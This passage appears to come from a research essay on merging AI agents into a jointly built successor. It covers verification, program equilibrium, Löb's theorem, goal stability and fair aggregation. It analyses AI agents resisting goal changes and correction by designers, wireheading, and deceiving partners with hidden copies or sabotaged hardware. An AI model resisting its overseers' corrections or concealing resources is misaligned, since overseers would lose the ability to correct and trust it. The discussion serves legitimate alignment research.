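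The table of plans for the cake supports this suggestion. An updateless successor with equal weights compares the plans by what Alice and Bob each expected at the start, and chooses the bet. When it sees a red cake, it follows the plan and gives the cake to Alice, without changing any weights. Critch and Russell's argument against fixed weights applies to a machine that observes before it chooses.

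Dai had not worked out the idea in detail and made an exception for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts an agent could in principle calculate but hasn't. Critch's theorem doesn't cover it either. This matters when two AIs disagree about the result of a long computation, because neither can yet list what follows from each answer.

Choosing a plan in advance also leaves the choice of weights open. *Geometric UDT*, a 2025 post about updateless decision theory, considers an AI that thinks humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies and will soon find out which. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and one full of puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies. If people care only about their own universe, the AI does best by providing whichever they value, which is worth 95 on average. If they care just as much about the universe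 that would have existed had human values been different, making rainbows in both cases is worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing otherwise, an average of 100. The AI therefore makes rainbows even when it learns that people want puppies.

If we treat the two possible sets of values as parties to a merger, we face the familiar problem of a straight frontier. The post's solution is to apply Nash's bargaining rule to the two sets of values, with a disagreement point at which the AI learns what people value and acts on it. No plan improves on the disagreement point for both sides, so the AI makes puppies for people who want puppies. One commenter objected that if people don't mind which universe gets what they value, making only rainbows is correct because rainbows take fewer resources to make. The author replied that a plan that ignores people's true values is a catastrophe for them,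 even if it looked best on average before anyone knew what those values were.

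## How can each side verify what the successor will do?

Before A and B hand over their resources, each needs to know which program the successor runs and what that program will do. Knowing the program doesn't guarantee knowing what it will do. Suppose it makes 100 paperclips and 100 staples a year, but also searches the whole numbers for one with a certain property, and switches to making only paperclips if it finds one. Both parties can read every line and be certain that the successor runs this program, but they still can't tell whether it will keep the bargain if they don't know whether such a number exists.

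Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can correctly determine how every program will behave. But A and B can choose a successor whose behaviour they can prove, as long as they can also make sure that the program they chose is the one they get.

### Building the machine in view of both sides

Tim Freeman, a contributor to the SL4 mailing list, proposed a way for one AI to show another what program it runs:

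1. A announces a program that it is willing to run.
2. A and B together monitor the manufacture of a new machine, and both see that it will run the announced program.
3. A gives all its resources to the new machine and shuts down.

B then knows which program it is dealing with, although it never learned what the original A was running. Dai saw that the same technology allows a merger if B also hands over its resources and shuts down. Dai called this secure joint construction, and the four-step procedure from the 2017 discussion is a version of it.

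Dai expected that verifying a new machine both sides watch being built would be much easier than checking the code of an existing AI. B didn't see A's history, so to confirm that A really runs the code it displays, B would have to examine all of A's hardware, including parts that A designed and can alter, while A knows the examination is under way. The new machine has no history before its construction, so both sides have seen all of it.

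Forged source code therefore doesn't threaten joint construction. A participant in *Self-modification as a game theory problem* similarly argued that a single agent building its own successor inside a virtual machine has a detailed and accurate view of the successor's insides, which it couldn't get from a stranger's code. Another participant added that this holds only until the successor modifies itself or has an experience that its maker doesn't observe. A and B must therefore keep watching the successor until the handover, after which they depend on its program.

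### What the parties still have to trust

B can rely on watching the construction only as far as it can trust the tools used. B may see the agreed source code go into a compiler, the software that translates it into instructions for the chip, but a compiler that A wrote could add other instructions. A chip that A designed could run the program correctly until it receives a secret signal, then depart from it.

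Engineers already face a mild form of this problem. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes chips that can prove to a distant party that the expected AI model is in place and that nobody has tampered with the code they are running. Anyone who relies on such a proof has to trust the companies that designed and made the chip, and trust them to keep their secret keys safe.

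MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that came fairly close to joint construction. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model ran in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. The enclave started only after both parties had approved the code, and they had agreed in advance who would receive the result. But running the model entirely on open-source software would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's proprietary code stayed in, and the parties could not inspect all of it. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, knew this and accepted it.

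Checking the enclave also depended on Google. Outsiders had validated the process for building its operating system, but each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can reproduce a build to check it against the original. Google's services also signed and verified the report of what was running. The pilot's designers put the extra computation at under 5%, so the main obstacle was the need to trust Google.

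Two companies can tolerate this because there is usually a chip maker, an auditor or a court independent of both. The last two blocs in Dai's 2008 message would have no such third party. They could watch the construction themselves, but the chips and measuring instruments would have to come from a factory that belonged to one side or the other.

The two blocs could start with tools simple enough for both to take apart, and use these to make better ones. They could also choose the successor at random. Suppose A builds 100 machines to the agreed design, and B randomly picks one to be the successor and dismantles the other 99. If A has sabotaged two or more, B will dismantle at least one of them. If A has sabotaged only one, B has a 1% chance of picking it and missing the sabotage. This works only if B can recognise sabotage.

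B can also use timing to check what A is running. If B knows exactly how A's chip works, it can write a program that finishes in ten seconds on that chip but takes longer on a simulation of it. B could then tell from a late answer that A is running the program in a simulation that A controls. But a fast enough computer could run the simulation in ten seconds, so B also needs to know an upper limit on the speed of A's hardware.

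B cannot tell from inspecting the successor whether A has held anything back. A could hand over everything B knows about but keep a hidden factory or a copy of itself. The successor might then be exactly the agent they agreed on and still face a rival that was supposed to have shut down. To rule this out, B needs evidence about A's past and about the territory, the kind of evidence that joint construction was meant to make unnecessary.

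### Cooperating by reading each other's code

Agents that can read each other's code might not need to merge. Economists and computer scientists have studied this possibility under the name "program equilibrium". Caspar Oesterheld explained it to the podcast host Daniel Filan in February 2026, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players can either add 1 to its own utility or add 3 to the other's. A player gains 1 by choosing the first option whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both chose the second.

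Each player can instead submit a program that reads the text of the other player's program and then makes the choice. One program that works is "if the other program is identical to this one, give; otherwise keep". A player facing this program gets 3 by submitting the same one and at most 1 by submitting any other. If both players submit it, neither has a reason to switch, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Oesterheld dated the setting to about 1984 and said that researchers had since reinvented it about three times, finding this program each time.

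*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Such programs would mostly fail to cooperate with each other if different people wrote them. Oesterheld gave two examples of small differences that would put programs in separate cliques. One programmer may type an extra space, or may write "if the two programs are different, keep; otherwise give". The two programs have the same purpose, but each keeps because the other isn't identical.

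Looser comparisons of text are easy to fool. In an early tournament for such programs, many entries searched their opponent's code for particular words. As Oesterheld remembered it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway, so entries that searched its genuine code still predicted its behavior wrongly.

A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does. But if both programs try this, each runs a copy of the other, which runs a copy of the first, and so on forever. Oesterheld's solution is a program that gives with some small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average. A player who always keeps gets an average of only 1.15 against this program, so cooperating is still the better choice.

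Researchers usually call such programs more robust than CliqueBot because they respond to what an opponent does rather than to the exact text of its code. Oesterheld told Filan that the field still has no formal definition of robustness. Most results show only that a pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium, which is also true of two CliqueBots. When he and his co-authors presented their work at a conference, a game theorist found it strange that nobody had defined the property everyone wanted.

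Code reading and merging can enforce the same agreements between two players. An agreement can hold if it gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone, which is 1 in this game. The programs, or the joint machine, carry out the agreed plan if both players have accepted it, and otherwise do whatever is worst for the player who hasn't. Some enforceable agreements are very lopsided. Suppose that a third of the time both give, and the rest of the time only A gives. A then averages 1 and B averages 3.67, but A still can't gain by backing out.

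Merging has some practical advantages over reading each other's code. The parties write one program together, so a stray space can't cause a mismatch between two versions. If the agreement involves a lottery, the joint machine can toss a coin, while two separate programs need a random number that neither can rig. Code reading also assumes that the code shown is the code that runs. To ensure this, each AI might have to go through Freeman's procedure, rebuilding itself while the other watches. Dai suspected that agents capable of this would end up running the same decision procedure anyway, which would make them a single agent spread over two machines.

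### How proof can replace identical code

An early LessWrong post, *AI cooperation in practice*, asked whether an AI built by humans and one built by aliens could cooperate despite having completely different programs. It considered programs that have access to their own source code and search through proofs about each other before acting. Barasz and colleagues developed this into a general theory.

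The basic agent is FairBot, which gives if it finds a proof that its opponent will give to it, and otherwise keeps. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can also express facts about programs if each program is coded as a number. If Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, FairBot never gives to an opponent that keeps.

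Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each waits for a proof about the other. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Suppose that, for some statement *Q*, a system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic can prove "if *Q* is provable, then *Q* is true". Löb's theorem states that the system can then prove *Q* itself.

The proof uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *Q* is true". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Suppose *L* is provable. The system can verify any proof, so it can prove that *L* is provable. It can also prove *L*, and from these two facts it can prove *Q*. By assumption, *Q* is true if it is provable, so *Q* is true. We have shown that if *L* is provable, then *Q* is true. This is equivalent to *L*, so we have proved *L*. *L* is therefore provable, and *Q* follows.

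For the two FairBots, let *Q* be "both give". Any proof of *Q* also proves that each program gives. Each program would find the proof that the other gives and would then give, because it is written to give when it finds such a proof. So Peano arithmetic can prove "if *Q* is provable, then *Q* is true", and by Löb's theorem it can prove *Q*. Each FairBot finds the proof and gives. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

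The argument doesn't require comparing the two programs' source code, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for some that use different axioms. However, it depends on which action needs a proof. If each program gave by default and kept only after proving that the other would keep, the same reasoning would show that both keep.

FairBot also gives to programs that give unconditionally, so it gets 3 from them when it could have had 4. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which gives only if it can prove both that its opponent will give to it and that its opponent would keep against a program that always keeps. For the second proof, PrudentBot may also assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without this assumption, it couldn't prove that FairBot keeps against a program that always keeps. FairBot does so only because Peano arithmetic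 can't prove that such a program gives, whereas an inconsistent system would prove everything, and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and gets 4 from unconditional givers by keeping.

These theorems are about agents that can search through all proofs. They still hold for agents that search only proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough, but Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that such programs would often be extremely inefficient. The theorems also concern a single choice between two options, whereas A and B want to know how their successor will behave for as long as it exists.

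### Why proof fails for an equally strong successor

Suppose A acts only after proving in some system *T* that the action is safe, meaning, say, that it serves the compromise. A wants to build a successor that uses the same system and follows the same rule. A can't check each of the successor's future actions, because the successor is meant to act in situations A hasn't foreseen. A knows only that the successor will prove in *T* that an action is safe before taking it.

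To approve the successor, A needs to conclude that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. For each possible action, A must therefore prove in *T* that "if *T* proves this action safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe, so A must still check the actions one at a time. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) identifies this problem, the Löbian obstacle, in agents that approve the construction of very similar agents.

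Löb's theorem helps FairBot because FairBot acts on its proofs. When it proves that its opponent will give, it gives, which helps bring about the cooperation the proof describes. The theorem hinders A because A needs to know facts that a proof does not help bring about, such as whether a bridge is safe. To conclude that a statement is true because the successor can prove it, A has to trust the axioms, and no consistent system of this kind can prove that it is trustworthy.

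A could get around the obstacle by building a weaker successor. If A adds to *T* an axiom that everything *T* proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses only *T*. But that successor can approve only something weaker than *T*. An agent that starts with ten such axioms, each stating that everything the system below it proves is true, can have ten generations of successors, each using a weaker system than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this weakening but considered the puzzle only partly solved. They also left open how self-modifying agents that reason with probabilities should make decisions.

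In a merger, the obstacle appears in the first generation. A and B want a successor at least as capable as either of them. If all three reason in *T*, neither A nor B can prove in general that the successor's conclusions are correct, even though both know its entire program. They could give the successor a weaker system, but it would then be unable to prove some things that they can.

### Whether partners and successors pose the same problem

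The 2017 post at the head of the discussion of mergers connected these two uses of Löb's theorem by arguing that cooperating with another agent and replacing oneself are the same kind of problem. In some decisions, such as whether to eat chocolate, an agent can work out what each option leads to. But when it deals with a partner or a successor, the result also depends on what that other agent does, and an agent can't fully understand another as powerful and complex as itself. An agent might therefore use the same code to evaluate a partner and a proposed change to itself.

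If this is right, a good theory of cooperation between AIs would also explain how an AI can safely modify itself, and neither problem could be much easier than the other. One reader expected a connection because a method for building a successor that its maker understands perfectly would probably also give a finite way to check whether two programs are compatible.

The post gives an analogy rather than a proof, and the two cases differ in an important way. B has to deal with A as it is, while a designer can discard any successor that is too hard to analyse. An agent also knows exactly what code its successor runs, but rarely knows this about a partner. A jointly built successor combines the two cases. A must judge it as a successor because it inherits A's resources, and must also suspect it as it would a partner because B helped to write it.

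### Löbian cooperation with a successor

A slightly earlier post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, tested the analogy on a toy problem. Someone asks a program X either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose code it can read, as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor that those accept, and so on. Otherwise it loses. To set aside the difficulty of finding proofs, X can consult an oracle that correctly reports whether Peano arithmetic proves a given statement.

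Chocolate stands for any behaviour that the makers want to preserve. X always says yes to it, and the problem is to find a good rule for accepting successors:

| X accepts Y if | Result |
|---|---|
| (never) | X wins but has no successors |
| Y's code is identical to X's | X wins but rejects any improvement |
| arithmetic proves that Y is a winner | X wins but rejects its own copy |
| arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, Y is a winner" | X accepts every loser |
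| arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X | X wins, and accepts its own copy and every proven winner |

The second rule is CliqueBot again. The third fails because of the Löbian obstacle. To accept its own copy, X would need a proof that every program that can be proved in arithmetic to be a winner really is one.

Löb's theorem makes the fourth rule fail, even though the rule looks like a natural way to apply FairBot's method. Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. If X accepts Y, X is a loser, so "if X is a winner, Y is a winner" is trivially true. So if arithmetic could prove that X accepts Y, it could also prove the statement X tries to prove, and X would accept Y. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves that X accepts Y. X therefore accepts a successor that fails at once, through the same kind of circular reasoning that lets two FairBots cooperate.

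In the fifth rule, a program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts its own copy because nothing can lose in fewer steps than itself. The proof that X is a winner goes one step at a time. X accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If arithmetic is sound, no successor that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two. Its successors then can't lose in two steps, so X can't lose in three, and so on for every number of steps.

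This avoids the obstacle because X proves only that Y is no worse than X, and never has to prove that X is a winner. The proof that X wins assumes that arithmetic is sound, and the people who build X, rather than X itself, have to make that assumption.

Dai suggested a related rule by email, under which X accepts Y if arithmetic proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and that Y accepts no successor X would reject. X accepts a copy of itself under this rule too. X would have accepted every later program in the chain, so they all say yes to chocolate, again if arithmetic is sound. The post's author found a program that the step-counting rule accepts and Dai's doesn't.

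Both rules need a program X that already meets the desired standard. That suits an AI that wants to replace itself, but A and B don't start with such a program. B has no reason to accept a joint successor just because it is no worse than A. The two parties must first agree on a program that serves the compromise and verify it directly. That program could then use one of these rules to choose its own successors. The chocolate test is also far simpler than testing whether a program serves a compromise, because a yes is easy to recognize, while the effects of a decision about paperclips and staples may take years to appear.

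### Promising proofs, or settling for probabilities

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, returned to the chocolate problem and proved that safety proofs will exist, instead of trying to prove safety directly, which is much harder. If a successor's code lets it act only after it has found a safety proof, its maker can read the code and establish that every future action will have such a proof. Löb's theorem blocks only the further step of concluding that an action will be safe because a proof of its safety will exist.

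Payor's method skips that step, so a program can approve others that reason as well as it does. Whoever runs the program must still believe that what the axioms prove is true. Payor presents this as a basic result, traces the idea to a comment from 13 years earlier, and expects the method to be brittle. For A and B, trusting the successor would then depend on trusting its axioms. If both already use the same axioms in their own reasoning, they could reasonably rely on them in a successor. If B uses an axiom that A considers false, a promise of proofs that use it gives A little assurance.

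The obstacle also assumes an agent that acts only on proof. People don't wait for a proof that their future selves will reason correctly, and an expected utility maximiser needn't either, since it can act on a high probability. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't stop agents that reason this way, but he didn't show that they would preserve themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic self-preservation results for expected utility maximisers under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a complete plan in advance.

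A and B can work with probabilities, but a probability is harder to justify when a rival has helped to write the program. If A builds a successor alone and tests it in 1,000 situations without a failure, it can be fairly confident about the next one, provided the tests resemble the situations the successor will face. If B proposed the design, B may have deliberately included a flaw that the tests would miss. A could ask B to supply a proof that the successor will behave as required, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The proof would protect A against hidden flaws only in the behaviour it covers, so the two sides would have to negotiate what it should cover.

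## Will the successor keep the compromise when it modifies itself?

Suppose A and B have checked that the successor's program serves the compromise, and have handed over everything. The successor can still rewrite itself afterwards, when neither A nor B is left to object, so they need a compromise that it will want to keep. The usual argument that it will keep the compromise is that rational agents protect their goals, but then it seems odd that A and B would give up theirs.

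### Why agents protect their goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from change. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. His page *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot that someone wants to modify so that it also values checkers. The robot resists because it would then play less chess, and it judges the change by its present goals, which don't include checkers.

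Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a mathematical model and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. At each step in the model, the agent chooses an action in the world and also the utility function it will use at the next step. It then observes something and chooses again. To compare its options, it adds up the utility it expects from all later steps, giving less weight to more distant ones. It could calculate this total in three ways:

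- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent scores the future with its present utility function and predicts what its changed self would actually do.

The researchers' example is a program that plays chess through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score of 1. Suppose a win is worth 1, the program now wins 60% of its games, and after the change it would play carelessly and win none. The three kinds of agent would value a game as follows:

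| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0 |

The hedonistic program makes the change. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, it would act only to survive and keep its perfect score. The ignorant program is indifferent to the change, so it might ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic program has a reason to avoid the change.

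Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's first program is optimal, every later program it adopts will make choices that are just as good by the original utility function. Every observation has a positive probability in their model, so adopting a program that would choose badly after any one of them would lower the agent's expected utility, and an optimal agent wouldn't do it. The same argument applies at every later step.

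Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal program never modifies itself, but his result left open whether other optimal programs might do harm. The 2016 theorem covers all optimal programs. It allows harmless changes, such as speeding up the agent's calculations. It applies only to situations that the agent actually reaches, so a later program may contain bad instructions for situations that its own choices rule out.

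### What A gets for changing its goals

A realistic agent refuses to change its goals only if the change would lead to a worse outcome by its present goals. Whether A would end up with fewer paperclips by rewriting itself depends on how B responds. The model leaves out such responses, because in it an agent's observations can depend on its actions in the world but not on its changes to itself. A therefore can't gain anything by changing its goals, since it could keep them, take the same actions, and see the same results.

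In the two-region territory, B can respond directly to A's change to its utility function. A realistic A judges outcomes by its original utility function. It expects 60 paperclips from war and 100 if both agents rewrite themselves to the compromise, so it rewrites itself. It evaluates the future the same way as the chess program that refused to change, but predicts that the world will respond differently.

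Omohundro allowed for such exceptions. According to Self-Aware Systems, a very poor system might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather keep only some of its original goals than be destroyed. A and B are in a similar position before their war, except that each can still bargain for a large share. If they build a joint successor, neither has to change its own goals. A can go on wanting only paperclips until it shuts down, and treat a successor that also wants staples as the best available way to get paperclips.

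### What the theorem protects

Once A and B are gone, no rival is left to reward the successor for changing, so it is in the same position as the chess program. If its utility function is a fixed weighted sum and it evaluates the future realistically, the theorem also applies to it, and any program it adopts will do at least as well by the agreed weights as its current one. The theorem assumes that the successor can work out what a changed version of itself would do, so it does not resolve the Löbian obstacle.

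The theorem protects the successor's score, but not necessarily its actions. This matters where the frontier is flat, because different plans can tie for the best score. Suppose the successor makes 110 paperclips and 80 staples only because its makers added a rule for breaking ties. It could delete that rule while tidying up its code without lowering its score. Drawing the weights by lottery beforehand avoids this weakness too, because the successor then strictly prefers its own plan.

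A successor that keeps its goals will also keep any mistakes in them. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent resists designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. If learning more about what people want would change its utility function, the agent would rather rewrite itself to stop learning. A and B can avoid this problem by giving the successor a fixed goal that already says how new information should count. They can't rely on adjusting its goals later, even if both survive and agree to the change.

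### Tossing the coin again

A preference for fair chances is harder to preserve than a weighted sum. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) discusses a parent who has one treat and two children. The parent doesn't mind which child gets it, but strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either of them, which violates the independence axiom. After one child wins the toss, the parent can give that child the treat or toss again, and the parent seems to have the same reason to toss again as to toss the first time.

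Scott Garrabrant's product rule has the same problem if the successor considers only the future. Suppose the successor has an indivisible cake to give to Alice or Bob. The rule multiplies Alice's chance of getting the cake by Bob's, so a fair coin toss scores 0.25 and giving the cake to either of them scores 0. The successor tosses the coin and Alice wins. Giving her the cake still scores 0 and another toss scores 0.25, so the successor tosses again. It will do the same after every toss, so nobody will ever get the cake.

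Machina noted that arguments of this kind rest on a hidden assumption called consequentialism. *Who Are I* (2021) explains this as applying the same preferences at every stage to whatever can still happen, which differs from the word's usual meaning in ethics. A parent who remembers that the losing child had a fair chance can reject this assumption and give the treat to the winner. Machina described people who adjust their preferences over time in this way, so that they still want to carry out their original plans.

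Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain why another toss would be unfair. If the successor tosses again when Alice wins but would have accepted a win for Bob, Bob's overall chance is 3/4 and Alice's is 1/4. The product of their chances falls from 0.25 to 0.1875, so a successor that evaluates the whole procedure accepts the first result. This reasoning doesn't rule out tossing again whoever wins, since one extra toss would then leave the overall chances equal. The objection to doing that is that it wastes time and, without a limit, never produces a winner.

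Bradley and Stefánsson hold that a chance can be valuable in itself, and that a 50% chance of a prize can be worth more than half the prize. On this view, ignoring the result of the toss would take back a benefit that the loser had already received. This may be true of the children, but it can't be A's reason for wanting the successor to keep its word. A values only paperclips, so a chance that produces none is worth nothing to it afterwards. A cares about the toss beforehand, because it joined the merger on the understanding that it would have a particular chance of winning.

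The successor can avoid this problem by modifying itself before the toss. At that point, it scores becoming an agent that will accept the result at 0.25 and becoming one that will toss forever at 0, so it chooses the first. The simplest method is to arrange to adopt the winner's utility function and drop the loser's when the coin lands. It will then have no reason to toss again. This also meets Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice, because the successor never has to follow a plan that it no longer prefers. But once Alice has won, a successor that looks only ahead scores binding itself to the result at 0, so it will refuse to do so.

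People with a strong sense of fairness don't always want to bind themselves either. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which subjects divided lottery tickets between two households. In effect, the winning ticket was drawn from 20, of which one household already held the 10 red ones and the subject assigned the 10 blue ones. Most subjects gave all the blue tickets to the other household, so that each had a 50% chance of winning. If they then learned that the winning ticket was blue, most divided the blue tickets evenly. This raised the first household's overall chance to 75%, since it won whenever a red ticket was drawn and half the time when a blue one was.

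About 40% of the subjects strictly preferred to commit themselves beforehand, and about 30% strictly preferred to stay flexible. But those who tended to reallocate tickets were disproportionately likely to want flexibility. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a consistent wish to apply a simple rule of treating people equally whenever there is something to divide. A successor with this attitude would change the odds its makers had agreed on, and would not consider its attitude a fault to repair.

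### When one party is more patient

Even a weighted sum can cause trouble if the parties value the future differently. Suppose A multiplies the value of anything it gets by 0.5 for each year it has to wait, and B multiplies it by 0.9. Economists call these numbers discount factors. The successor can carry out one of two projects. One gives each party 10 units of utility in year 1, and the other gives each of them 14 in year 2. With equal weights, the successor's view depends on when it makes the comparison:

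| | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0: 10 in year 1 | 5 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Year 0: 14 in year 2 | 3.5 | 11.34 | 7.42 |
| Year 1: 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Year 1: 14 next year | 7 | 12.6 | 9.8 |

In year 0 the successor plans to wait for the 14. If it reconsiders in year 1 and again weights the parties equally, it takes the 10. A prefers the 10 and B prefers the 14 in both years, but A's preference becomes stronger relative to B's once the 10 is available immediately.

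Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that if the parties have different discount factors, any method of combining their utility functions is inconsistent over time unless it ignores a preference they all share or follows only one party's preferences. Weighted sums always have a present bias, so the group is less patient about immediate choices than about the same choices further in the future. The main theorem is the same in the version published in 2015.

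A realistic successor wouldn't leave itself set to return to equal weights. In year 0, it can foresee that this reset would lead it to take the 10 in year 1. By its present calculation, that would give it 7.0 when it could have 7.42. It therefore has a reason to rewrite itself immediately to prevent the reset.

In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2016) showed that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency combines two requirements. Stationarity means that delaying two options by the same amount never reverses a preference between them. Time invariance means that the agent has the same preferences about what lies ahead whatever the date. Together, these imply dynamic consistency, which means that the agent later still wants to carry out the plan it earlier judged best. But an agent can be dynamically consistent without them. If the parties differ in patience, the successor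 can't have stationary preferences, but it can still keep to its plans if its preferences about what lies ahead change with the date.

To do this, it must multiply each party's weight by that party's discount factor every year. After *t* years, the weights on A and B are in the ratio

*w*₁ × 0.5<sup>*t*</sup> : *w*₂ × 0.9<sup>*t*</sup>,

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights they agreed on at the start. If they start with equal weights, A has about 36% of the total in year 1. The successor then scores waiting for the 14 at 10.6, which is more than 10, so it carries out its plan. Millner and Heal proved that a successor of this kind is consistent only if its weights change in this way.

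The weights change only because the successor recalculates them each year from the present. If it always counts each party's utility from the date of the merger, the original weights stay fixed. Similarly, when the parties have different beliefs, the weights shift with evidence but the weights on whole plans stay the same. A weighted sum calculated from a fixed date fits the model of Everitt and colleagues, so their theorem implies that the successor will keep it.

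The drawback is that the patient party ends up with nearly all the weight. From equal weights, A's share falls to 5% after five years and to less than 0.3% after ten. The deal can still be good for A, because A cares little about those later years when it signs, and B can compensate A in advance with a larger starting weight. Suppose the successor can make either 100 paperclips or 100 staples each year, forever, and A starts with 80% of the weight. The successor makes paperclips in years 0, 1 and 2, and staples ever after. Judged from the start, A gets 87.5% of the value it would get from paperclips every year, and B gets about 73% of the value it would get from staples every year. Dividing each year's production evenly would have given each only 50%.

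Resetting the weights would destroy this bargain. The successor would again put 80% of the weight on A in year 3 and make paperclips from then on, so B would never get any staples.

Millner and Heal use an example of twins who inherit a fortune at 60 to illustrate why resetting is unfair. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, and a planner gives them equal shares. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers. A time-invariant planner sees two people with equal claims and takes some of Bertha's savings to make their holdings equal again. Millner and Heal expect most people to think that Ada should live with the consequences of her earlier spending.

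They find time invariance more plausible for successive groups of people, such as generations of citizens deciding how much oil to extract. Each new generation trades off its own members' opinions and is not obliged to keep the weights its predecessors used. Two AIs that merge once and shut down are more like the twins, since the same two parties bear all the consequences. If the original AIs survived and renegotiated every year, they would risk the oil problem.

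The evidence from human groups is not clear-cut. Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory subjects to choose payments for people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent. Millner and Heal reply that the subjects made each choice only once, so the experiment shows that their preferences weren't stationary, but not that they would have abandoned a plan. They also cite a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, which strongly rejected the hypothesis that couples act like a single person with one discount factor. Many households did fit a model in which each partner's weight in the couple's decisions shifts over time.

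### Closure under merging

Dai's suggestion about decision procedures that stay the same under merging provides a more general test. Researchers have already looked for procedures that are closed under self-modification, meaning that an agent using one would not want to replace it. If a procedure is closed under merging, two agents that use it would agree to build a successor that uses it too. Without this property, a proof that the original agents keep their goals might not apply to their successor.

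A successor that maximises expected utility keeps the compromise in simple cases. Suppose A and B have the same prior and build a successor that gives A a weight of 60 and B a weight of 40. The successor later meets a third agent, C, and they agree to merge with equal weight. The new weights are 30 for A, 20 for B and 50 for C. A still has 1.5 times B's weight, so the second merger preserves the terms of the first, and C can deal with the successor as it would with any single agent.

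Closure can fail, as it does for Dai's all-or-nothing AIs, which may agree only on a successor that strictly prefers a coin toss. They can restore closure by tossing the coin before they build the successor. Ordinary discounting fails too, because two agents that discount from the present with different factors can't build a successor that discounts from the present with a single factor. Garrabrant's product rule does better on merging, since a weighted product of weighted products is itself a weighted product. But it fails on self-modification if the successor considers only the future, as the endless coin tosses show.

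Updateless agents, which choose a complete plan at the start, avoid the failures caused by reassessing the future later. Critch and Russell's hidden coin gives some further support to Dai's idea that updateless decision theory might already be closed under merging. If A and B each rank complete plans by expected utility, a successor that ranks plans by the weighted sum of A's and B's expected utilities also maximises expected utility in the hidden-coin world. Like its makers, it chooses a plan once. A later merger with C works the same way, with a three-sided die in place of the coin.

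That argument assumes all the parties can list every plan and calculate what it is worth to them. It also takes the weights as given, so two updateless agents could still fail to merge because they can't agree on the weights. Dai offered no proof, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's later results on updateless agents cover only self-preservation, which is half of the test.

A full proof would also have to cover logical uncertainty, which Dai set aside. Suppose A and B disagree about a distant digit of pi that neither has calculated, and they want a successor that will favour whoever turns out to be right. To compare plans, the successor must consider what would follow if the digit were 7 and if it were 3. At least one of these cases is a contradiction, and standard probability theory gives every contradiction a probability of zero. The successor therefore needs some other way to reason about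 the digit before it can choose a plan.

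## What stops one side from backing out?

Even if the successor would keep the compromise forever, it is no use to B if A backs out before the successor has the power to carry it out. A could back out while the resources are being transferred, or after losing a coin toss or bet that was part of the deal. If A keeps some power of its own, it could also turn on the successor years later.

The economist Schelling (1980) pointed out that a bargain needs a promise whenever it leaves either side an incentive to cheat, so the ability to make a believable promise is valuable. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a company's legal privileges. A company without this right would struggle to borrow money, because it couldn't bind itself to repay.

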